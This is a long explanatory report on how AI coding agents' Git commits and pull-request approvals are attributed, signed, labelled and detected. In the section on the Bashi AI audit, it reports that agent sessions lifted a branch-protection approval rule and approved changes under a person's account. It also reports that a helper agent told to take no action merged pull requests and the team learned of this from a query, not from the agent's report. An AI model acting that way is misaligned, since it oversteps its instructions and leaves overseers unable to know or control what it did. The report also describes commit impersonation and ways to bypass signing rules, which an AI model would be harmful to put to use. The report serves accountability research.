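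The blogger's organization required signatures on all commits and had to turn this rule off before it could merge Copilot's work, since there seemed to be no way to exempt Copilot alone. The blogger concludes that dropping the rule was worth it because code review and automated security checks did more to protect the project. That may be true of the code's quality, but the rule would also have stopped the unsigned imitation.

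GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) confirms that the agent couldn't sign commits, and that GitHub disabled it in repositories with rules it couldn't follow. By November 2025, administrators had a better workaround, because they could exempt Copilot from the signing rule and keep the rule for people. The exemption applies to the agent's account, so copying Copilot's name into an author line would not have been enough to use it.

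On 3 April 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that the agent now signs every commit, so repositories that require signatures no longer need to exempt it. According to the announcement, the badge gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The cryptography protects against tampering, but the claim about who made the commit depends on how GitHub controls the key, which the announcement doesn't describe. GitHub says elsewhere that Copilot can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly, so the company's systems presumably make the signature outside the agent's reach.

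The June 2025 imitation would be easier to spot today, but only for a reader who knows that real Copilot commits always have a badge. A more careful imitator could get a badge too. Suppose Dana names Copilot as the author and herself as the committer, then signs with her own registered key. Because GitHub checks the committer, the commit would pass, and its badge would read "Verified" unless Copilot's account has vigilant mode turned on. To catch this, a reader has to check who the committer is and whose key made the signature.

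### What the signature covers in Dana's commit

Whoever signs the date fix, the signature protects the same things.

| Part of Dana's change | Does the signature protect it? |
|---|---|
| The parser and every other file | Yes, through the tree's ID |
| The project's earlier history | Yes, through the parent's ID |
| The author's and committer's names | The text is protected, but it may be false |
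| The sentence "All tests pass" | The text is protected, but it may be false |
| The address of the session log | Yes |
| The session log at that address | No |
| A Git note with the test results | No |
| The pull request's description and comments | No |

A signature on "All tests pass" is valid even though the agent ran only the date tests. The signature does prevent anyone from rewording the message without detection. If another test turns out to fail, Dana can't change the message to "Date tests pass" and keep the old signature.

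False statements can also get into a signed message by accident. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted* describes a known bug in which the model copies someone else's `Co-authored-by` line from the project's history. The script that should add the correct person then doesn't, because the commit already has such a line. A signature on that commit would still verify, even though the message credits the wrong person.

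Similarly, the signature covers the session link's address but not the log it points to. Nobody can change the address without breaking the signature, but whoever runs the website can change or delete the log, and the signature will still verify. Protecting the log would require a signature or digest that covers its contents.

### What merging does to the signature

A signature is valid only for the exact content the signer signed, so it survives a merge only if the commit stays unchanged. An ordinary merge keeps the commit and its signature, and when someone merges on the GitHub website, GitHub signs the merge commit that this creates.

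After a squash, GitHub signs the combined commit with its own key, which shows that GitHub made the commit. The signature covers the final message, so it is valid even if the person merging deleted the session link. If one of the squashed commits falsely named Copilot as its author, the combined commit would list Copilot as a co-author and still have GitHub's signature.

A squash can even turn unsigned work into signed work. Mergify's *(Un)signed commits* describes a pull request with unsigned commits, for a branch that required signatures. GitHub's website disabled the merge button, but a squash through GitHub's API went through. Mergify, which makes a tool for merging pull requests, reported this as a security bug. GitHub replied that the behavior was intended, because the branch received a single commit with GitHub's signature, and that it didn't consider its own signatures "less" verified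 than a user's. The rule therefore guarantees that each commit on the branch has a verified signature, but not that the people or agents who wrote the code signed it.

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* now also says that on a branch that requires signatures, only the person who opened a pull request can squash and merge it on the website. Copilot opens its own pull requests but isn't allowed to merge them, so nobody can squash and merge them there if the rule is taken literally. A team would have to use a merge commit or do the squash on someone's own computer.

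"Rebase and merge" on GitHub's website drops the signatures, so GitHub suggests rebasing locally and pushing the result instead. Dana can then sign the rebased commits with her own key, which leaves Copilot as the author and Dana as the committer, with a valid signature from Dana. The careful imitation has the same author, committer and signature, so someone who reads only the main branch can't tell whether Copilot wrote the change or Dana just typed its name. The original commit with Copilot's own signature could show which happened, but the rebase has left it out of the main history.

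## What happens when an agent works under a person's account?

A coding agent on Dana's laptop is a program she started, so it normally has the same access to her files and logins as her text editor does. When the agent commits, pushes or approves a pull request, other people see the same thing as if Dana had done it herself.

### What a local agent inherits

The laptop holds several settings and logins, and each one affects a different record.

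| What the agent finds | What it can do with it | What other people see |
|---|---|---|
| Git's `user.name` and `user.email` settings | Make commits | Dana as author and committer |
| A saved token or SSH key for GitHub | Push commits | Dana as pusher |
| The login for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program | Open, approve and merge pull requests | Dana as the person who did so |
| Dana's signing key, if it is available | Sign commits | A valid signature from Dana |

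If Dana administers the repository, the `gh` login also lets the agent change the repository's rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also applies the aliases and functions in the user's shell startup file, so a shortcut Dana wrote to commit and push in one step works for the agent too.

Poehnelt's *Agent Identity for Git Commits* recommends setting environment variables such as `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME="my-bot"` for each command, without changing the developer's settings. But this changes only the names inside the commit. Pushing still requires a login, and an agent without its own will use Dana's.

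Telling the agent not to push doesn't remove its access to the person's account either. Anthropic distinguishes between instructions, which influence what Claude tries to do, and permission rules, which determine what Claude Code allows.

### A project where agents wrote every commit

Usually nobody can count the unmarked commits that agents make under people's names, since that would require knowing who really wrote each one. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a mathematics project in which agents translated part of a famous proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People set the goals and settled disagreements with the published proof, but agents wrote all the code and made all 2,778 commits in the project's history up to 24 June 2026.

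| How the commit identifies its author | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account is the author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person is the author and an agent is the co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person is the author, with no mark of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Someone who read only the author lines would credit people with 2,314 commits, or 83.3% of the project. Early on, agents ran in the developers' own terminals, inherited each machine's Git credentials and added no trailers. The team set up bot accounts and co-author lines only later. This setup produced the 71.6% without anyone needing to hide anything, but the figure reflects one team and can't serve as an estimate for other projects.

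The discussions on GitHub had the same problem. Automated reviewers with bot accounts started all 6,426 comment threads on particular lines of code. Of the 790 replies, 782 came from people's accounts, and Lu and colleagues report that agents wrote all 782. To a visitor, these replies would have looked like a developer answering a bot.

### The Bashi AI audit

A false name on an approval is more serious than one on a commit, because many companies treat the approval as evidence that a second person checked the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how reliable that evidence was at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, where Adam Manji is technical lead of the three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls for protecting customers' data. It planned to show the auditor that every change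 to the main branch had passed a required test and been approved by someone other than its author.

Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and worked mostly through Manji's. One session tracked the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approved or merged something, and matched each to the event that followed in GitHub's records. A match counted only if the event came within ten minutes after a direct command, or within four hours after a script that waited for tests. In a hand check of 30 matches, one was wrong. Claude Code deletes its session files after about 30 days, so the files went back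 only to 14 September, but they cover the whole period in which the team worked under the approval rule.

From the start of that period on 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those from a bot that updates dependencies. An agent session submitted each approval, in most cases through a script that checked whether all the tests had passed and then approved.

Administrators sometimes suspended the rule in the first few days, but it stayed on from 3 October. From then on, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, again not counting the dependency bot's, and all of them met the requirements.

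| Who approved it, according to GitHub | Who opened it, according to GitHub | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | The lead | 185 |
| An engineer | The other engineer | 7 |
| Only the lead, through an agent session | An engineer | 71 |

For 71 merges (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval. In 57 of those, a mark on the change also showed that an engineer's agent had worked on it. GitHub displayed these 57 as one person's work approved by another person, though one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval.

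The other 192 approvals may not all have been purely human work either. Manji had no session files from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking the agents' findings and deciding what to post. The engineers also weren't confident that they knew whether a colleague or an agent session had prepared a pull request, rating their agreement with that statement at 2 and 3 out of 5.

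### Why the lead could not tell which decisions were the lead's own

For some of the 86 approvals, the agent relayed a decision Manji had made. For others, Manji had told a session to review the change critically and decide. Both kinds ended with the same command from the same account, and Manji kept no record of which was which. The session files contain the agent's review and the command it ran, but they don't show whether Manji had read the change or who decided to accept it. Manji doesn't claim that all 71 merges lacked a human decision, because nobody can now establish who decided.

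By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the product that customers use. Manji expects an auditor to attribute the approvals of these changes to the technical lead, and plans to disclose how agents submitted them.

The shared login also gave agents control over the approval rule. On 25 September one session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another lifted it. That second session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. Four days later a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the number ten seconds later. Most of the later suspensions were part of a recorded emergency security fix, so the agents weren't necessarily defying anyone. But every change to the rule in the session files came from an agent, and GitHub had no separate identity to record for the agent.

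Written instructions were a weak substitute for restricting the login. In August, one session started a helper agent to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The helper merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team discovered this from a routine query, not from the helper's report. Of the 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, 35 were text only, with nothing to enforce them.

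All of this comes from one small company, and the person who audited the approvals owned the account that made them. Manji used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper, and no outside auditor has assessed the evidence. Still, Manji had more evidence to examine than many teams would. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 53% said they restricted what agents could access, but only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions.

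### What GitHub's push attribution stops

GitHub has long checked who is pushing, but its public record of the pusher soon expired. GitHub's announcement *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (12 October 2026) describes a permanent record of who pushed each commit, which GitHub shows next to the author and committer. An optional repository rule, `Committer must match pusher`, blocks a push if the committer's email address isn't one that the pusher has verified. For now, only GitHub's Enterprise customers can use the feature, and they have to request access.

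The rule targets commits forged in another person's name. Suppose a thief breaks into the account of Sam, a new contributor with permission to push to Dana's library. Commits from Sam might get a close look, so the thief enters Dana's name and email address as author and committer. Sharma and Kancherla report that unknown attackers had successfully used this kind of impersonation against open-source libraries. OpenZiti's *Why We Verify GitHub Commits* gives the commands for a variant in which a user called Bob rewrites a commit to make it appear to come from `github-actions[bot]`, the account of GitHub's automation service. GitHub would reject both pushes under the new rule because neither Sam nor Bob has verified the address in the committer line.

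| What happens | Pusher on GitHub | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief using Sam's account names Dana as committer | Sam | Yes |
| A thief using Sam's account names Dana as author and Sam as committer | Sam | No |
| Dana pushes her own commit | Dana | No |
| An agent on Dana's laptop pushes a commit in her name | Dana | No |

The thief can get around the rule by forging only the author line, as the second row shows. Sam's name would still appear as the pusher, so anyone investigating the commit would know which account to examine.

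The last row has no such clue. GitHub identifies the pusher from the login, and Dana and her agent use the same one. The committer's address is her verified address, so the agent's push passes for the same reason hers does. Push attribution would not have clarified the approvals at Bashi AI either, since GitHub had already correctly recorded which account submitted them.

The rule can also prevent honest labelling. If Dana follows Poehnelt's advice and names `my-bot` as the committer, but the agent pushes with her login, GitHub will reject the commit. She could add the bot's address to her own account and verify it, but GitHub would then link the bot's commits to her. Projects that upload everyone's work through one account, as JetBrains does with a bot, would have to exempt that account or leave the rule off.

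### Giving the agent its own account

A more thorough remedy is to give the agent a separate login. Coder's *Agentic Git Identity*, a guide for users of its Mux agent software, recommends this to make attribution clear, prevent accidental damage and let a project block agents, but not people, from merging into the main branch. The developer registers a second GitHub account, creates an access token for it, sets the agent's name and email address in Mux, and configures Git to log in with the token. GitHub would then record the agent's account as the pusher, and an administrator could give that account fewer permissions than Dana has.

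Setting up a second account for the agent takes some work. Coder suggests GitHub's older "classic" type of token because it is simpler to configure, but the setting it uses grants full control of private repositories. Dana would therefore need to limit which repositories the account can reach and avoid making it an administrator. For people who don't want a second account, Coder offers a script that adds a co-author line to every commit made from inside Mux, but the agent still uses the person's login, with all its permissions.

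A separate account also does little good if the agent can still find Dana's login on the same laptop. Claude Code has a local sandbox that limits what shell commands can reach, but Anthropic warns that hooks and certain other helper programs run outside it with the user's full access. The cloud version keeps Git credentials outside the environment where the agent works, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The agent sends its push to an intermediary program, which adds the real GitHub token only after making checks, such as whether the push is going to the permitted branch.

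Manji proposes separate accounts too, but says they aren't enough for approvals, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The paper's solution is a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of a project. If the file lists only people, and the repository requires a code owner's approval, agents can comment and even approve, but their approvals won't satisfy the requirement. Only people should be able to change the protection settings, and no agent should have access to a person's login for approvals. With that access, a session could still approve as the technical lead, who would be one of the people listed in the file.

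Manji had not tested these measures. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using the lead's account, although the company planned to change this before its audit. The main drawback would be the extra time required of people. Agents used the lead's account to approve about 30 of the engineers' pull requests a week, and under the new arrangement a person would have to submit each approval. That person could still approve without reading, but the company would know who had approved the pull request.

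Separate accounts can also open a loophole in a two-person rule. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so when Dana's agent opens one through her account, a colleague has to approve it. If the agent has its own account, Dana can ask it for a change and then approve the result herself, so two accounts are involved but only one person. GitHub has closed this loophole for Copilot, as Manji notes, by not counting the approval of whoever requested the work. It can do this because it knows who started each Copilot task. It doesn't know who started a task for an agent account that Dana registered herself, so the project would need its own rule that someone else must approve.

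## How often are agent commits labelled, and can missing labels be recovered?

Nobody can count agents' unlabelled commits directly, so researchers have counted existing labels, read projects' labelling rules, and trained programs to recognize agents by how they write. Label counts are also accurate only if the labels are true, and in April 2026 a change to Microsoft's VS Code editor made some of them false.

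### When VS Code credited Copilot by default

VS Code's `git.addAICoAuthor` setting controls whether the editor adds `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to a commit message. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the setting arrived in version 1.110 in March and was `off` by default. A Microsoft product manager then proposed changing the default to `all`, which labels a commit after any use of AI, even accepting a suggestion that completes a line. A colleague on the VS Code team merged the change on 16 April.

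Accounts of the episode disagree about which versions had which default. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's own notice and reports that the default changed in three consecutive releases. The other evidence fits that count. A user's complaint, *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, names the first of the three. The German news site heise tested version 1.118 for *WTF* and found a narrower default, `chatAndAgent`, which, judging by its name, excludes suggestions made while typing. The default was due to return to `off` in 1.119.

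A bug also added the Copilot line to commits that developers had made with VS Code's AI features switched off. One developer discarded a commit message that Copilot had drafted, typed a new one, and still got the credit line. The line didn't appear in the commit message box, so developers saw it only afterwards, in the Git history. It's FOSS reports that no release note announced the change, but users in the complaint thread found an entry for it between two features that the notes highlighted.

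Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologized and said the team had wanted to support a feature that customers expected and similar tools already had. The fix restored the old default and corrected the faulty detection but left existing commits unchanged.

A false label can harm a developer. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool the company hadn't approved. If Dana's employer allowed only one assistant and her commits credited another, she would have to prove she hadn't used it, with no evidence from Git. Anyone counting Copilot's co-author lines from that spring also has to allow for commits Copilot didn't contribute to. Horikawa and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a commit as Copilot's only if Copilot's account was its author.

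### Switching the label off

Labels are easy to omit because the main tools let users turn them off. Codex users can do so by emptying the `commit_attribution` setting, and VS Code has gone back to adding no label unless the user requests one. In Cursor's forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, the company replied that users could disable the line under Agent > Attribution, and that it had updated its documentation to make the option easier to find. One participant thought that opting out should be difficult, because anyone debugging or reviewing code wants to know where it came from.

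VelvetShark's *TIL*, a blog post updated in November 2026, gives the instructions for Claude Code. Adding `"attribution": false` to the settings file removes both the co-author line, which now includes the name of the model, and the "Generated with Claude Code" line in pull requests. An older form of the setting has three separate parts:

```
"attribution": {
  "commit": "",
  "pr": "",
  "sessionUrl": false
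}
```

The third part removes the session link that Claude Code adds to work from its cloud sessions and from sessions the user controls remotely. Someone who doesn't want to advertise a product could blank the first two parts and keep the link, which is much more useful to an investigator than the name. But the short form is simpler, and a developer who only wants Claude off the project's list of contributors may not think about the link.

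One person can also turn off labels for a whole team. Anthropic explains that a settings file in the project's `.claude` folder is shared with every teammate once somebody commits it. The team's Claude Code commits then have no labels, even those of people who never opened the file. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.281 don't recognize the short form of the setting, and VelvetShark warns that they ignore the entire file.

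### What projects ask for

Different projects give developers opposite instructions. Many now keep a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents read before they start work. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and found such a file in 26.3% of them. Language models then split the files into 341,852 statements and classified each one.

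| Rule about crediting AI | Require it | Prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| In commit messages (share of files with any rule on commit messages) | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| In pull requests (share of files with any rule on their descriptions) | 5.7% | 1.9% |

The two rows look more like a disagreement between projects than a shared policy of disclosing AI use in the pull request and keeping it out of the Git history, because the bans and the requirements mostly come from different repositories. Most files with rules on commits or pull requests don't mention AI credit at all.

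The percentages are rough because they come from a small model, Claude Haiku, and Zarzycki didn't correct them for its errors. The models' topic labels also matched each other far more often than they matched the human reviewer's. A two-to-one majority for bans in commit messages could still hold despite a fair number of mistakes, but the percentages aren't reliable to the decimal place.

Rules written for people favour disclosure more. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for policies on AI contributions. They found 245, added those of 36 well-known projects and organizations, and reviewed all 281 manually. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code.

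| What the policy states about disclosure | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors must disclose AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
| Disclosure is not required | 13 | 4.6% |
| Nothing | 131 | 46.6% |

The search found a policy in only about one in eight of the popular repositories, so most projects have no written disclosure rule for people. The rules that exist vary widely. The JavaScript runtime Deno rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. Python's developers appreciate disclosure but don't require it. The maintainers of `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, allow contributors to use AI but tell them to "remove any LLM co-author tags" and take full ownership of every line. A contributor to all three would need to change their AI tool's settings between projects.

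The policies also tend to put the disclosure in pull request descriptions, which Git doesn't store. Of the 105 places they name, 68 are pull request descriptions and 28 are commit messages. A contributor can follow a policy that names only the pull request description and leave no disclosure in the repository. The file-sharing project Nextcloud asks for disclosure in both places, so that each commit remains traceable.

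Disclosure policies usually require contributors to describe how they used AI or name the tool. Only nine ask for the model's version. Hora and colleagues have no category for a link to the agent's session, although Plate, a text-editor project that welcomes AI-written pull requests, asks for prompts or session logs "if possible".

### Counting the labels

Even where projects request disclosure, labels are rare. Li, Chase and colleagues (*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, 2026) searched the commits and pull requests of 19 scientific Python projects from January to September 2026. They first removed the projects' standard template text so that its questions about AI wouldn't count as disclosures.

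| Median share with an AI disclosure | 11 quantum-computing projects | 8 other scientific projects |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Pull requests | 0.43% | 4.56% |

All eight of the other projects ask about AI use in their pull request template, but only three of the quantum projects do. This may explain part of the difference in the second row, though the rates varied more within each group than between the groups. A project's rate can also depend heavily on one person's habits. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 had a disclosure, and a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with disclosures over the project's whole history. If that maintainer changed one setting, the project would appear to have almost stopped using AI, even if its actual use stayed the same.

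Li and colleagues treat the rates as a lower limit on actual use, and their survey suggests that actual use is much higher. Of 917 people in the quantum software community who answered a question about AI, 715 (78%) used it for quantum tasks. That is hard to reconcile with a true rate of half a percent, although it doesn't show that 78% of commits had AI help, because the tasks included reading papers and learning concepts.

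The best-known figures on how credit varies between tools come from *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), a study of 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025. It found explicit credit, such as "generated by", in 80.5% of the commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. These percentages cover only commits that mentioned each tool, so they don't measure how often Claude's or Copilot's users label their AI-written commits overall.

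Kraishan's sampling method rules out that reading. Kraishan searched GitHub's commit messages for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "ai generated", and took up to 1,000 results for each term. An agent's commit that didn't mention AI had almost no chance of being included. The sample also includes commits with messages such as "add Copilot support", where a person may have written all the code for a feature that works with Copilot. The study counts these as mentions without credit, which lowers Copilot's percentage even though nobody concealed anything. The search method also explains why 95.2% of the sample mentions an AI tool, which Kraishan describes as widespread AI use.

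Much of the gap between the tools could come from their defaults. Claude Code adds the credit unless the user opts out, while for most of that period a Copilot user had to type it. This is a simpler explanation than Kraishan's, which is that developers are managing how others see them and each tool's users are forming their own customs, though some developers surely do think this way. The defaults could also account for much of the rise in explicit credit, from almost none in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025, which Kraishan partly attributes to the growing use of Claude. It's unclear which projects the figures represent, because Kraishan describes a minimum of 100 stars for each repository, but the study's breakdown puts 92.8% of the commits in repositories with fewer.

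Defaults affect other counts too. Zarzycki found a Claude marker in 88.0% of the repositories that had instruction files and at least one AI-marked commit among their latest hundred. That figure reflects both Claude Code's popularity and its practice of labelling its work, and nobody can separate the two effects. A developer who switches from Claude Code to a tool without a default label will appear in any such count to have stopped using AI.

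### Recognizing agents by how they write

If agents write differently from people, a program might be able to identify their unlabelled commits. Horikawa and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. The commits came from three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were in general use.

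In the last period, 169,761 commits had a bot account or trailer that identified one of five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Jules. Another 2,654,096 had no recognized sign of AI and didn't come from a known bot, and the study calls these human. It leaves out Codex because its labelling rules couldn't identify Codex's commits.

The researchers then deleted every line that credited an agent, linked to a tool or came from a vendor's template, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained several detectors on some of the repositories and tested them on others, so that no detector could succeed by learning the habits of one project's staff.

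Three measures describe how well a detector works. It gives each commit a score, and a higher score means that the commit looks more like an agent's. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one:

AUC = P(score of an agent commit > score of a human commit)

Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Using the scores means choosing a threshold and flagging every commit that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged commits that agents wrote, and recall is the share of agent-written commits that get flagged.

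| What the detector used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the message and the code change | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| 32 measurements, such as message length and number of lines per file | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |

An AUC of 0.859 sounds impressive, and a precision of 33.2% sounds poor, but both describe the same detector. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all commits that agents wrote, which was 5.9% in the test. For 10,000 commits, the sum is:

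Agent commits: 10,000 × 0.059 = 590

Agent commits flagged: 590 × 0.497 ≈ 293

All commits flagged: 293 ÷ 0.332 ≈ 883

Human commits flagged: 883 − 293 = 590

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of the human commits, but there are 16 times as many human commits as agent ones, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones by two to one. If agents had written half of the 10,000 commits, its precision would be about 89% with the same error rates. If a project like Deno, which rejects work on suspicion, relied on this detector, most of its accusations would be wrong, and it would still miss half of the agents' commits.

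Agents may have written some of the 590 commits counted as false alarms. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if they found no AI label, so an agent's commit with its trailer switched off would count as a false alarm. The true precision could therefore be higher than 33.2%. It could also be lower, because the detector learned from the same mislabelled commits as examples of human work. The researchers don't know which effect is larger and plan to inspect by hand the highest-scoring commits they had counted as human.

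A more modest use of the scores is to decide which commits to check first. Agents wrote 31.6% of the top 1% of commits ranked by the 32 measurements, about five times the base rate. In the example, a maintainer who checked the 100 highest-ranked commits would find about 32 of the 590 agent commits.

### Why long messages give agents away

Most of the signal comes from the length of the message. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. A detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the detector that used 32 measurements.

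The researchers checked this by comparing each agent commit with a human commit of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month. For Claude Code, the AUC of the word-based detector fell from 0.860 to 0.600, and the AUC of the 32 measurements fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Copilot remained easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.692 respectively. Using only the words in the code change, the detector did little better than chance for either agent, scoring 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

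More sophisticated models gave similar results. The researchers gave 16 labelled examples to GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and asked it to score a balanced sample of 4,000 commits. Its AUC was 0.802, about the same as that of the simpler detectors on that sample. CodeBERT, a model trained on both programs and text, had an AUC of 0.852 from the message alone and 0.589 from the code alone.

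Dana's message about the date bug has 26 words, more than most people write and far fewer than Claude Code's usual 73, so its length would give a detector little evidence. She could remove even that clue by asking the agent for one-line messages, which many projects prefer anyway. A colleague who explains every change in three paragraphs would look like an agent. People's messages have also been getting longer since before agents arrived, so length may become a weaker clue even if nobody tries to hide their use of agents.

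Template text in commit messages can make a detector look better than it is. Copilot names the person who started a task as co-author, and 85.2% of the sampled Copilot messages had a `Co-authored-by` line, compared with 6.0% of human ones. Copilot's pull requests also typically begin with a commit called "Initial plan", a phrase that can end up in the message after a squash. When the researchers left these lines in, the AUC for Copilot on the size-matched pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907. These lines are in effect another label, which a developer could delete as easily as the first.

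### New agents and later months

A detector in daily use would face agents that didn't exist when it was trained. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by removing one agent at a time from the training data, together with every repository where it appeared.

| Agent missing from training | AUC from 32 measurements | AUC from words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
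| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The detector that had worked best on agents in its training data did little better than chance on Claude Code. It had apparently learned which words each agent uses most, which doesn't help it identify commits from a new agent. The high scores in the last three rows are based on few commits, only 75 for Devin, and may partly reflect message length, because the detector had learned to associate long messages with Claude Code.

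Thresholds carried over to a new agent even less well than scores did. With a threshold chosen on the other four agents, the detector that used measurements flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Anyone using it to estimate Claude Code's adoption would have concluded that almost nobody used the agent.

Detector performance also varied over time. The researchers trained a detector on data from June 2025 and left it unchanged for the next 14 months. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The dip coincided with a fall in the share of Copilot messages containing "Initial plan", from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, so a change in how people merged Copilot's work may have caused it. A chart based on such a detector could show AI use falling and rising while actual use stayed the same.

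Retraining with a year of additional examples raised the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code in August 2026 from 0.631 to 0.801, but made no clear difference for Copilot. Retraining also requires new commits that are known to come from an agent, and researchers get those from labels. If most developers switched their labels off, researchers would run out of reliable examples for retraining the detectors meant to replace those labels.

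The test is also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because it hid labels on commits whose authors had been willing to show them. Someone who deliberately conceals an agent's work may also rewrite the message, split up a large change or edit the code, and experiments with masked labels can't measure how well a detector would handle those changes.

### Why 97.2% answers an easier question

A much higher figure circulates from an earlier study. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reported an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying the agent behind a pull request. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are:

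F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

All 33,580 pull requests in that study came from agents, and the program chose which of five agents had written each one. It had no option for a human author, so it would have attributed a pull request that Dana wrote herself to one of the five. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the program would find undisclosed AI work, although the paper recommends the program to maintainers for that purpose.

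The task was even easier because Codex had written 64.9% of the pull requests, so a program that always answered "Codex" would have been right that often. The 97.2% is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, so the rarest agent, Claude Code, has little effect on it. The program recognized only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the others to Devin.

Ghaleb's next study, *AgenTag* (2026), found a further problem with the method. The first study's most important clue had been the share of commit messages with more than one line, but a trailer takes up its own line, so a one-line message with a trailer counts as multi-line. *AgenTag* removed credit lines, tool links, templates and product names before measuring anything, and the share of multi-line messages fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. The first study had also described Codex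 as the agent with extensive multi-line messages, whereas *AgenTag* found that Codex writes unusually short ones.

*AgenTag* also added the missing comparison with human work, using 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. On a set split equally between agents and people, it told the two apart with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. In a stricter test, on projects with both kinds of work that it hadn't trained on, the title and description gave an F1 of 0.81. Code was again the weakest clue, at 0.65.

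A pull request has a description and often several commit messages, so it contains more text to judge than a single commit, but precision still depends on the share of pull requests that agents write. If *AgenTag* misclassified human and agent pull requests at the same rate and agents wrote 5.9% of them, an F1 of 0.89 would mean a precision of about 34%, nearly the same as for single commits. Agents may well open a larger share of pull requests in some projects, where precision would be higher.

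The AUC of 0.84 that Ghaleb reports for unseen agents doesn't contradict the poor results for Claude Code and Copilot above, because the two studies tested different things. *AgenTag* tested whether a pull request from an unfamiliar agent could be recognised as different from those of four known agents. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar agent's commit could be told from a person's, which is what a maintainer would usually want to know.

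Identifying Claude Code's work depends heavily on its markers being left in place. The text-based version of *AgenTag* identified it among five agents with an F1 score of 0.72 with the markers and 0.45 without them. Scores for Codex and Copilot fell by only about 0.01 each without their markers. Claude Code's style alone was the least distinctive of the five, and it often works under a developer's own account, where a missing label matters most. Its exact scores are less certain because it was the smallest group, with 458 pull requests.

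*AgenTag*'s most useful evidence comes from labels that earlier researchers had overlooked. Of the 6,618 pull requests classed as human in the dataset because they came from people's accounts, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of AI, such as a credit line or a link to a session. These signs were excluded from the detector's input, yet they appeared in 39.1% of the 87 of these pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's.

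Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests that the detector scored highest. Of these, 14 explicitly disclosed agent use, 16 had the structure and style typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. This suggests that the detector picks up real features of how agents write, and that agents probably wrote some of the other high-scoring pull requests too, but it doesn't establish which ones.
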